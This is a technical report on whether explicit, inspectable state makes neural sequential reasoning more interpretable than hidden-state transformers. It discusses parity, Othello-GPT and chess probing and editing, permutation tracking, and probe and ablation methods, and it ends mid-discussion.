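# Does explicit, inspectable state make neural sequential reasoning more interpretable than hidden-state transformers?

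## What explicit state means and how an interpretability gain could be tested

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. It uses weights, which are numbers adjusted by training on examples, to compute intermediate numbers called activations for each input. The people who train the network choose its layout and the examples but not what the activations will mean, and looking at the activations usually does not reveal their meaning. Interpretability is the effort to work out what networks have learned and how they reach their outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies weights and activations.

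The problem is worst when a network reasons in steps, because the result of one step has to reach the next. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes intermediate results along as long lists of unlabeled numbers. Other designs keep them in named variables, memory slots, a small set of fixed states or written text, which a person can read. Whether this makes these designs easier to understand depends on what "explicit" means and what counts as evidence.

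### State, and two ways to hold it

In the task that *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (Van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) calls streaming parity, the input is a string of bits, and the output after each bit is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the outputs are 1, 1, 0, 1. A machine with two states solves the task by switching states on each 1 and staying in the same state on each 0.

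In this report, state is the information from earlier steps that a system needs in order to continue correctly. For parity, that is a single bit, however long the string. The histories "1, 0" and "1, 1, 1" share the same state because both contain an odd number of 1s, so adding the same later bits to each always gives the same correct answer. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) write the general pattern as sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), where the new state sₜ depends on the old state sₜ₋₁ and the new input xₜ. A system that loses sₜ₋₁ must work it out again from the original inputs or get the next step wrong.

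This requirement does not fix the form of the state. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) requires only that a network's vector hold enough information to recover the right state at each step. Here is the same computation with its state stored in two forms.

| Bit read | Named variable `parity` | Unlabelled vector |
|---|---|---|
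| (start) | 0 | (−2, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | (2, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 2) |
| 1 | 0 | (0, −2) |
| 1 | 1 | (2, 0) |

The vector comes from an invented network whose state has two coordinates. Neither coordinate alone gives the parity. The first, for example, is 0 after the second bit, when the parity is odd, and also after the third, when it is even. The sign of the two coordinates' sum gives the parity, positive for odd and negative for even, and the sign of the first minus the second gives the latest bit. At each step, the network takes the sum, reverses its sign if the new bit is 1, and combines the result with the new bit, without using the difference.

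The vector is an example of hidden state, which is held in a list of numbers whose coordinates have no assigned meaning. The middle column is explicit state, whose location and form the designer fixed in advance so that a person can read it directly. `parity` is also a named variable, a part of the explicit state with a declared meaning and set of possible values.

### How networks carry state forward

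A recurrent network keeps one vector and updates it at every step. Van Rossem and Saxe write this as hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), with a separate function that turns hₜ into an output. Whatever the network retains about the past has to fit into hₜ. If two histories produce the same vector, the network treats them identically from then on.

A transformer has no such bottleneck. It splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or, here, bits) and gives each token position its own vector. Every layer reads from that vector and adds its result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Layers pass results to later layers through the stream, which does no computation itself. What one layer adds stays there unless another layer cancels it.

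Each standard layer has two parts. The first, attention, takes information from the streams of other tokens and adds it to the stream of the current one. In a language model, attention can use only the current and earlier tokens. The second part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the stream, which carries information from one layer to the next.

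The coordinates of the stream carry no labels because, in theory, none of them is the natural place for parity. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that individual coordinates do have some special significance in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm, but the coordinates still have no declared meaning. The stream is also crowded, because a single multilayer perceptron typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates. The stream has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

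Because information flows upward through the layers, Mozer and colleagues argue, a transformer that computed parity by the flip rule would have to store the state after each bit in a higher layer than the state before it, and a long enough string would use up the layers. But a transformer can attend to all the bits, so it can instead compute the parity of neighbouring pairs in one layer, combine the pairs in the next, and finish a string of n bits in about log₂ n layers. On 1, 0, 1, 1 the pairs give 1 and 0, which combine to give 1. This is the right answer, although the parity of the first three bits is never computed. Even fewer layers can be enough, since Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026) prove in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that the minimum for parity is two. A search for a running state in a transformer may therefore find nothing because the model solved the problem without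 one.

### Four properties that go under one name

People who call a state "explicit" may mean that it has a fixed location, that it has declared names, that it takes a finite set of values, or that all information passed between steps goes through it. A state can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a recurrent network's hidden vector hₜ has a fixed location and carries all the information passed from one step to the next, but it has no declared names and its values are usually continuous.

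A designer can name a state variable, but the trained network may not use it only as the name implies. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, constrain a transformer so that its residual stream holds a fixed set of named variables, each in its own part of the vector. Suppose instead that a designer labels one real-valued coordinate `parity` and trains the network. The values 1.00 and 1.03 would both be read as odd, and the network could use the small difference to encode something else. This is leakage, where a declared variable carries information beyond its declared meaning. A variable with only two possible values leaves much less room for it.

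Restricting the state to finitely many values also protects against drift. In the invented network above, an error of 0.1 in the sum would still be there a thousand steps later, because each update either keeps the sum or reverses its sign. Chung and colleagues prove that if a recurrent network's update for a given input is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, and the network preserves its states exactly, it cannot shrink errors in the directions that separate one state from another. Small errors at each step can then add up until the states can no longer be told apart. Discretisation forces a continuous vector to take one of finitely many values, which removes any error too small to push the vector to the wrong value.

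Sole passage is the easiest property to take for granted. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) train a controller (the neural part of a system that decides what to read and write) to work on a grid of symbols. Every symbol on the grid is visible, but the controller also has an internal state, and its next action depends on both that state and the symbol in front of it. Someone who could see only the grid would not have enough information to predict that action.

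### The case for explicit state

The strongest case for explicit state is that people can read a displayed variable without a second model, which also makes mistakes easier to find. Suppose a parity network reads the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 and displays 1, 0, 0, 1. Its last value is correct only because two errors cancelled: it flipped on the 0 at the second step and failed to flip on the 1 at the third. A test of final answers would miss both errors, but anyone reading the trace could find them.

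In *A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution*, Silva (2026) judges a network that executes small programs by whether its chosen operations and the full history of its registers (numbered storage cells, as in a processor) match those of a reference machine. Each instruction may change only its destination register, so anyone who finds a wrong value can look up the instruction that wrote it.

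The effect of an edit to the state should also be predictable. If we set `parity` to 0 after the second bit and let the network read the remaining bits, 1 and 1, the final answer should change from 1 to 0. We can predict this from the variable's name and the flip rule without running the network.

Then there is verification, which seems to me the largest prize of the four.

Parity has two states and two possible inputs, which makes four transitions. If those four transitions and the starting value are correct, the procedure is correct on strings of every length. Testing all strings of 20 bits takes more than a million runs and still doesn't show that the procedure works on strings of 21 bits. Papazov and colleagues extract finite-state controllers from trained networks and give proofs of this general kind for them, covering arithmetic on inputs of any length. The proofs need further assumptions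 to apply to the neural controllers themselves.

Friedman and colleagues also argue that methods for explaining an ordinary transformer after training give partial and sometimes misleading insight rather than a complete and faithful description of its algorithm. If a model can instead be converted into a readable program, a programmer can set a breakpoint and watch the variables change.

### Two doubts, and the tools that bear on them

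A model may not use its visible state to compute its answer. For example, a transformer could record the running parity of its input bits in a labelled slot. Its later layers can still attend to the original bits, so they can recompute the answer from those and ignore the slot. Every value in the slot would be correct, but editing one would not change the answer. This is bypass, in which a model solves the task through an unlabelled path and leaves the visible state unused. It can also happen in networks with an external memory.

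The other doubt is that hidden vectors may be decodable anyway. Researchers test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen quantity from hidden vectors. In the invented network, a probe that adds two numbers recovers the parity every time, so a labelled variable would have saved the reader one addition.

How much this weakens the case for explicit state depends on what a probe can establish, which is less than its accuracy suggests. Another probe on the same vector could subtract the two numbers and recover the latest bit, also without error, even though the network never uses that bit again. Information can be present in a vector without affecting what the network does, which Barez and colleagues call the probe causality problem. A flexible probe may even compute the answer itself, for example by learning parity from a vector that only stores the bits. One safeguard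 is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. A probe also finds only what its trainer thought to look for, so it is a poor guide to a transformer that combines bits in pairs.

To learn whether a network uses some information, researchers have to intervene. Ablation removes part of a network's activity to see how its behaviour changes. Removing the difference between the entries of the vector (2, 0) leaves (1, 1), and every later parity is still right, but removing their sum leaves (1, −1), and the parity is lost. Results are less clear in real networks, because a spare copy of the information elsewhere can make up for the missing part.

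Activation patching copies activity from one run into another to see which parts determine the output. For example, copying the vector (0, −2) from a run on the bits 1, 1 into a run that has just read 1, 0 makes the network output 0 instead of 1 after two more 1s. So a hidden vector can be both decodable and used by the network. A fair test therefore compares an explicit design with an ordinary network that someone has carefully probed and patched. The explicit design improves interpretability only if it supports conclusions that the ordinary network does not, or supports the same ones with less work.

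### Four tests

Four tests make that comparison concrete. Parity supplies an example of passing and failing each.

| Test | Question | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible | Can a person read the state's value without training a decoder? | `parity` shows 1 after the bits 1, 0 | The vector shows (0, 2) after the same bits |
| Complete | Is the declared state the only path that carries relevant information forward? | The next step receives `parity` and the new bit, and nothing else | The next step can also attend to all the earlier bits |
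| Used | Does changing the state change later behaviour as its declared meaning predicts? | Changing `parity` from 1 to 0 reverses every later answer | Changing `parity` leaves the answers as they were |
| Checkable | Can someone verify the computation on every input in a stated domain? | Four correct transitions and a correct start cover all strings | A million sampled strings turn up no error |

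Legibility is the easiest property to achieve, but it guarantees little on its own, as the ignored slot shows. Testing whether a model uses a variable requires editing the variable and predicting the effect in advance. Without that prediction, a change in the output shows that the variable matters, but not that it represents what it is named for.

Completeness is harder to establish from outside. Barez and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree, the share of a behaviour that the identified parts account for. They report that a circuit (a set of components singled out as responsible for a behaviour) typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. Anyone who wants to rely on the visible state has reason to worry about the rest, which nobody has read. The test here is stricter and requires that no other path exist. A designer can meet it by giving the next step no input except the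 visible state. In an ordinary transformer, attention reaches back to every earlier token, so someone has to show that the other paths carry nothing relevant.

A network can also pass the test of use but fail this one. If it combines the labelled slot with a parity it recomputes from the original bits, edits to the slot will only sometimes have the predicted effect.

How a claim about a program can be checked depends on which inputs it covers. A computer can test every string of up to eight bits, but a claim about all strings needs a proof. Testing a sample from either set does not show that the program is correct on the whole set, even when its code is readable. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) describes learned programs, readable as Python, that made no mistakes on their sampled tests but failed on other inputs.

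## Finding the board in transformers trained on game moves

Othello-GPT is the best-known transformer with a readable state that nobody designed. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it a board or the rules. They then looked for a representation of the board in its hidden vectors.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with four discs in the middle. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs, and every trapped disc then changes colour. One move can change the colour of discs several squares away, so a list of moves does not directly show which discs are black now. A conventional program would store the board and update it after each move.

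Othello-GPT reads each move as a single token, such as D3, and predicts the next one. It has eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. On unseen games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the random-game network, 5.17 per cent for the championship network and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Memorised games cannot explain the trained networks' low error rates. When the researchers retrained the network without any game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

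### Reading and editing the board

For each square, Li and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the hidden vector whether the square was black, white or empty. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the vector's coordinates. A nonlinear probe, here a small two-layer network, can also combine coordinates in more complicated ways. These are the error rates at the best layer for each network:

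| Probe | Untrained network | Championship network | Random-game network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. The untrained network is a more useful baseline, because even random weights pass on some information about the moves. If the nonlinear probe were computing the board from that information itself, it should do well on the untrained network too. It barely improves on the linear probe there, so most of what it decodes from the random-game network must come from training.

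To test whether the network uses this board, the researchers edited it. If the probe read a white disc on E6, for example, they adjusted the hidden vector in small steps until the probe read a black disc there. They then let the network finish its computation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had five legal moves, they took the network's five most likely moves and counted the illegal ones, plus any legal moves missing from those five. Over 1,000 positions, the average count was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 errors compared with 2.59, so the network cannot have been recalling boards from its training.

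Changing a piece's colour in the model's internal board required edits to several layers in a row. After an edit to only one layer, the next layer tended to restore the old colour, because it could still draw on vectors that the edit had not changed. If a named variable were the only way to pass the colour to later steps, an edit to that variable would persist.

### Mine and yours

Linear probes got at least a fifth of the squares wrong, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network stores its board in a nonlinear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same random-game network with different labels. The probes had to predict whether a square was empty or held a disc belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). Accuracy at the best layer rose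 from 75.0 to 99.6 per cent, higher than the 98.7 per cent that a nonlinear probe reached with the old labels.

A linear probe cannot recover a disc's colour from the network's mine/yours labels because the colour also depends, through a product, on whose turn it is. Let m be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then m × t, with +1 for black and −1 for white, and no weighted sum of m and t gives their product. A direction in the vector that corresponds to black before one move corresponds to white before the next. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, so it could convert the network's mine/yours labels into the researchers' black/white labels.

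The failed probes scored roughly what this account predicts. About 53 per cent of squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and picked colours at random for the rest would be about 76 per cent accurate.

In hindsight this encoding makes sense, since the rules of Othello treat both colours alike and the network predicts moves for both players. But nobody could read the board this simply until someone guessed which variable the network represents. The earlier, wrong guess was misleading because it still produced a plausible finding, that the network represented the board nonlinearly. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of projecting our preconceptions. They also found a direction for whether the latest move had flipped the disc on a given square, which someone looking only for the board would not have tested for.

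The right labels made editing simpler as well. The new edit is one addition:

x′ = x + αp

Here x is the vector in the residual stream, p is the probe's direction for the desired reading, such as "C4 is mine", and α sets how far to move x along p. In the invented parity network, the direction (1, 1) encodes the parity. Adding −2 times (1, 1) to the vector (0, 2) gives (−2, 0), which changes the parity from odd to even without changing the latest bit. In Othello-GPT, Nanda and colleagues applied this edit at every layer. The predicted moves had an average of 0.10 errors after flipping a disc and 0.02 after erasing one, compared with about 2.7 without an edit.

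### Chess and other rules

These successes came from a network trained on millions of random games, and the same linear methods had worked poorly on the championship network. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship collection was too small. He trained transformers on 16 million human chess games written in standard notation. A linear probe identified which of 13 possible contents each square held with 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.7 per cent on an untrained network.

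Karvonen then picked a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the residual stream. Before the edit, 40.5 per cent of the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece, compared with 92.0 per cent after it. In one example, however, erasing a pawn also made the probe's readings of the other pawns less distinct.

The chess vectors also held information about the players' skill. A probe could tell strong players' games from weak players' games with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent on an untrained network. Adding a direction for high skill to the vectors raised the network's win rate against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent in games that began with 20 random moves. Someone who decoded only the board, even without error, would therefore miss a variable that affects the network's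 next move.

Later work has extended the Othello result to more models and to games with different rules. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that seven different language models all learn the board layout. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on pairs of games with different rules. One variant flips only the two outermost trapped discs, and another removes trapped discs altogether. Probes for ordinary Othello could edit the network's internal board in these variants nearly as well as probes made for them. Someone who has decoded the hidden board state for one game may therefore not have to start again for the next.

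They also tried ordinary Othello with the tokens scrambled, so that each square had a new name. Probe directions for the two vocabularies looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. After rotating the whole space to align them as closely as possible, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment. The network had learned the same representation of the board in two orientations, which a reader could not have seen from the raw coordinates.

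When the same moves produce different boards under two sets of rules, the network also needs to track which game is being played. Chawla and colleagues traced the signal that identifies the game mainly to layers 4 and 5. They altered this signal before any move had revealed the game, then measured the probability on moves that are legal in only one of the two games. Ordinary Othello's share of that probability rose from 0.48 to 0.68 when they altered the signal in one direction and fell to 0.01 when they altered it in the other.

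Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for structure shared across the directions that a linear probe learns. A standard linear probe for Othello has 192 separate directions, three for each square, and does not represent the fact that "C4 is mine" and "C4 is empty" concern the same square. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label, and maps the hidden vector to a matrix B. The score for a label on a square is rᵀBf. This probe reaches 99 per cent accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the standard probe. Among the learned square vectors, about 60 per cent of a square's nearest neighbours are also its neighbours on the board.

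Edits made through this probe also change the predicted moves correctly, but Lee and colleagues tuned the edit strength separately for each test position, which makes low error counts easier to reach. They do not claim that Othello-GPT itself builds its board from squares and labels. They still had to guess in advance what structure to look for.

### When the network does without the board

Nanda and colleagues compared the layers at which Othello-GPT computes the board and the legal moves. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, which suggests that the network does not always work out moves from the complete board. Edits to the board still worked in this half of the game, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, so the network was still using the board, but it seems to have a shorter way to find legal moves as well. Late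 in the game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a cruder rule may often be enough.

Smaller networks can ignore a readable board altogether. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found a linearly readable board in Othello networks with a single layer, the smallest of which played legal moves about 95 per cent of the time, but editing that board did not steer the next move. Even in an eight-layer network, edits to either of the last two layers had no effect, although probes were close to their most accurate there. (Deleting a probe's direction and training a new probe on what remains is a stricter test of use.)

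A readable state can also be inconsistent. If two move sequences lead to the same board, the same continuations are legal after both. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used this fact to build a test that needs no probe. The network fails on a pair of such sequences if it accepts a continuation after one and rejects it after the other. It accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1 per cent.

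"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" argues that accuracy on the next move is weak evidence that a model tracks state. In a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs deep, a program that chooses columns at random and remembers nothing makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. The paper's main example is a transformer trained on random routes through Manhattan. It named a legal turn almost every time, and a probe recovered its current intersection with 99 per cent accuracy. But for half the states, it failed a test of whether it allowed the same continuations after different routes to the same state. A street map reconstructed from its routes contained impossible streets and flyovers.

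Vafa and colleagues also tested Li and colleagues' two networks. The random-game network scored 0.98 out of 1 for consistency, and the championship network scored 0.00. When Vafa's team replaced a tenth of the moves with other legal ones, the random-game network still completed 97 per cent of games without an illegal move, while the championship network did so in 5 per cent.

The network behind the strongest Othello results passes the test, so the test does not undermine those results. The championship network scores zero even though a nonlinear probe reads about 90 per cent of its squares correctly, which shows that high probe accuracy does not guarantee a pass. The zero may not be entirely due to a bad internal board, because two human games that reach the same position can reveal different things about the players' skill, which the chess networks tracked. Differences in skill would not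 explain illegal moves after a few unusual ones.

Another dispute concerns how the network computes the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it combines many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, rather than using one compact procedure. A commenter replied that this may be close to the best such an architecture can do. The reply is plausible, since eight layers are too few to update a board move by move through a game of up to 60 moves.

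Game networks can do more than apply local rules. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the engine Leela Chess Zero represents future best moves and relies on these representations in some positions. But Leela receives the board as input, so this finding does not show how a network builds a board from moves.

### Decoders that can find anything

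All the readings above assume that the decoder is not computing the answer itself. As a safeguard, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the control task, in which a second probe is trained on random labels, one for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. In their part-of-speech tests, linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes of similar accuracy.

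Selectivity, the gap between a probe's real score and its control score, can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its real score, although a different test had made it look the most selective of the probes compared. One reason is that a vector that identifies a word also identifies the random label assigned to that word, so the control score reflects the representation as well as the probe. Researchers now design the control around the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a hidden state's position helps to predict the result, so the control labels depend on position, and selectivity measures what the probe reads beyond position.

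*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that interventions also have this problem if the decoder can be arbitrarily complex, even though they test what the network does with its state. In the method it examines, a researcher proposes an algorithm and trains a reversible map that recodes the network's hidden vectors as the algorithm's variables. The researcher then swaps a variable between two runs, maps the result back into the network, and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would.

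The theorem states that if any reversible map is allowed, some map will make any network match any algorithm for the task perfectly. It needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same vector.
- Every output can still be reached from every layer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
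- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the hidden vector still identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm's output from that vector and return a new vector that produces the same output.

In experiments, the match appeared even without the last assumption. Sutter and colleagues took language models with random weights, which could not name the person who receives something in a sentence. They still found maps that matched the models to an algorithm for this task with 100 per cent accuracy.

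The paper also contains the best replies. A perfect map can exist without being learnable from limited data, and the learned maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from training. As training went on, the linear maps' scores tracked the network's real ability much more closely, although they were sometimes higher. The researchers take this as a hint in favour of linear maps but say they cannot justify it formally.

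This objection applies less to Othello-GPT than the theorem might suggest. The maps in the theorem's experiments are trained on the outputs they are supposed to produce. Nanda and colleagues fit their directions only to labelled boards, and their edit for a given square and label adds the same vectors whatever else is on the board. A fixed vector cannot compute which moves have become legal, so the network must do so. Li and colleagues use a more flexible, nonlinear probe, but they also trained it on boards and not on the moves that should follow an edit.

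### Othello-GPT on the four tests

The scores below are for the Othello-GPT network trained on random games, the strongest of these cases. It is weakest on verification because, unlike the parity machine, it has no declared update rule to check, and its low error rates come from sampled games.

| Test | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | Fail | Reading the board takes a trained probe and the right choice of labels |
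| Complete | Fail | Attention still reaches every earlier move, and some late moves appear before the full board does |
| Used | Pass, with small errors | Edits to enough layers change the predicted moves as the rules of Othello require |
| Checkable | Fail | No proof covers all legal games |

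## Whether small transformers and recurrent networks use the state that probes find

Researchers can use a probe to read the board from Othello-GPT's vectors, but it is hard to tell how the network computes that board. This is easier to study in simpler tasks such as permutation tracking, where a network receives a series of rearrangements of a few objects and outputs the resulting order. A short program can compute the correct order after every step, so researchers can compare it with the network's vectors at each position and layer.

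Here are three objects and three swaps:

| Swap | Order afterwards | Number of swaps so far |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A B C | even |
| Positions 1 and 2 | B A C | odd |
| Positions 2 and 3 | B C A | even |
| Positions 1 and 2 | C B A | odd |

The state is the current order of the objects. Three objects have six possible orders and five have 120. Unlike in parity, the sequence of the inputs matters. Making the last two swaps in reverse sequence would give A C B.

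Li, Guo and Andreas (not the Othello-GPT team) chose this task in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) because many other tasks, including simulating any finite-state machine, reduce to tracking five objects. They generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements and trained GPT-2 and Pythia language models to give the order of the objects after every rearrangement. Most of their experiments used a 12-layer Pythia model.

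### Four ways to reach the same order

Li and colleagues compared the trained models with four algorithms. The sequential algorithm applies one rearrangement per layer, as in the table, and passes through B A C and B C A before reaching C B A. A 12-layer model using this algorithm would run out of layers after about a dozen steps.

The parallel algorithm finds the answer in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence. This is possible for three objects because two counts, the parity of the swaps and a number of rotations modulo 3, determine their order. No such algorithm exists for five objects unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

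Like the pairwise method for parity, the associative algorithm combines neighbouring steps first. In the example, the last two swaps together bring the last object to the front, whatever the objects are. Applying this combined move to B A C gives C B A without going through B C A. Seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements.

The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Here there are three swaps, an odd number, so the answer must be A C B, B A C or C B A. The algorithm then combines neighbouring swaps to choose among those three orders.

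These algorithms move information through the layers in different ways, and two measurements can detect the differences. First, the researchers changed the opening rearrangement of a sequence, which changes the final answer. They then copied vectors from the original run into the changed run at one layer, for every position up to a chosen point, and checked whether the original answer came back. In the lowest layer, copying the first position is enough to restore it. In higher layers, the effect of the first rearrangement has spread to later positions, so they had to copy more positions. Second, they trained linear probes at each layer to predict the current order and its parity.

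| Algorithm | Stretch to copy, going up the layers | What probes can read, going up the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Grows by one position per layer | The order at one more position per layer |
| Parallel | Jumps to the whole sequence after a fixed layer | Every order and parity from a fixed layer |
| Associative | Roughly doubles with each layer | The order at twice as many positions per layer |
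| Parity-associative | Roughly doubles if the change kept the parity, otherwise jumps to the whole sequence | Every parity from a fixed early layer, and the orders as in the associative case |

Every model the researchers analysed in this way matched either the associative or the parity-associative pattern. They found no evidence of the sequential algorithm, or of the parallel one even for three objects, where it would work. Sometimes the order of the training data alone decided whether a model learned the associative or the parity-associative algorithm. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on ordinary text, and towards the parity-associative one if they had not. Training a model on parity first pushed it towards the parity-associative algorithm. Model size made little difference.

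The two kinds of model can be equally accurate on the training lengths but give different probe results. A linear probe can read the parity from early layers on in parity-associative models, but only at the last layer or not at all in associative models. A parity result from one model may therefore not hold for another with the same design and task. Associative models generally handled longer sequences better, though both kinds lost accuracy steeply at some length, usually close to the longest they had trained on.

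Neither algorithm follows the step-by-step chain of orders that a person would look for. In the associative algorithm, the answer after the eighth rearrangement combines the order after the fourth with the joint effect of the fifth to the eighth. The order after the fourth is computed from the order after the second in the same way. The orders after the third, fifth, sixth and seventh rearrangements are not used. These models still compute those orders at other positions, because they are trained to give an answer after every step, but editing the order after the seventh should not change the eighth answer. A transformer that only had to give the final answer would not need to compute the skipped orders.

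This describes an idealised algorithm. Li and colleagues stress that a model can match the patterns without implementing the algorithm exactly, and that the real mechanism is probably more complicated. In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Belinda Li suggests that researchers might build on the methods transformers already use instead of making them reason sequentially, as people do. That may well improve accuracy, but anyone inspecting the model would have a tree of partial products to read instead of a list of states.

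### State that moves up the layers

In both learned algorithms, the layer where a state first appears depends on how many steps came before it. Mozer and colleagues regard this upward movement as a general weakness of transformers. Information never flows back down, so the lower layers cannot use what the higher layers have computed about earlier words.

They illustrate this with a story about Fred, who takes the day off work, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. A user asked a 2025 Gemini model whether Fred should wear boots or sandals, and the model gave advice for a river bank. The user then asked whether Fred would find a cash machine at this bank, and the model replied that this was highly likely. Earlier research on another model had found that its vector for "bank" was ambiguous in the lower layers and clearly represented the river meaning only in the higher ones. When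 the model processes the next question, its lower layers have access only to the ambiguous version and can link "bank" to money before the correct reading becomes available. Newer models make this mistake much less often, but information still flows through their layers in the same way.

Running the same layers several times does not remove the limit on the number of steps, because each new state must still come later in the computation than the previous one. To track an arbitrary state indefinitely, a model must send information from its higher layers back to its lower ones, for example by writing out its reasoning as text.

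This means that the state isn't always found in the same layer. A probe trained on one layer may recover the state well after ten steps but badly after fifty. In an ordinary transformer, a researcher therefore has to find the right layer as well as the right direction.

### Boxes in pretrained language models

Models trained on ordinary text may not build up a state. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained models short texts about putting objects into seven boxes, removing them or moving them. Each text ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

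The researchers looked for the state at the last word, "the", by which point the model has processed the whole text. In CodeLlama-13B, linear probes predicted which box each mentioned object was in with less than 30 per cent accuracy. Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the box in question were nearly 90 per cent accurate, although guessing would give about 50 per cent. The earlier contents of that box did not show up in lower layers, although they would have if the model processed the changes one by one. The model seems to gather the relevant facts all at once, after it reaches the question.

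The same study found a variable that a probe can read but the model does not use. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", a probe can detect that the jar has left Box 2 from the vector at "jar" or, more accurately, from the vector at the box number. When Tang and colleagues erased the signal at "jar", the model listed the jar again. Erasing it at the box number had no such effect. The model relies on a tag that marks the jar as removed but does not record which box it came from.

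This finding predicts a mistake that the standard test texts cannot reveal, because no object in them is in two boxes. Suppose a text puts the hat in Box 3 and then says to remove the hat from Box 0. The hat should stay in Box 3, but CodeLlama-13B left it out in 84 per cent of such cases and the larger Llama-3.1-70B in 49 per cent. Erasing the tag brought the hat back in 66 and 59 per cent of those failures, respectively. The more accurate probe would have led readers to expect correct answers in these cases.

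Tang and colleagues suspect that their models differ from those trained on permutations because their texts name each object whenever something happens to it. A model can then look up the relevant sentences, which it can't do when an instruction mentions only positions.

### A deleted direction that a new probe could still read

A common form of ablation deletes a probe's direction from the hidden vectors. Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe* that this usually leaves the variable in place. Researchers are therefore not justified in taking a large loss of accuracy after the deletion as evidence that the network needs the variable, or a loss near zero as evidence that it does not.

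In Jiang's experiments, small four-layer networks learned each of three tasks: parity, three-object permutations, and the depth of nested brackets. In the bracket task, the network gives the number of brackets still open after each symbol, so for "( [ ]" the answers are 1, 2, 1. Some of the networks were transformers, and others were LSTMs and GRUs, which are older recurrent networks with gates that control what the hidden vector keeps. The rest were Mamba and Mamba-2, which are state-space models, a newer kind of recurrent network. Their update is linear in the old state, so training can process a whole sequence in parallel.

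In each network, Jiang deleted the direction that a linear probe had found and trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the first probe's.

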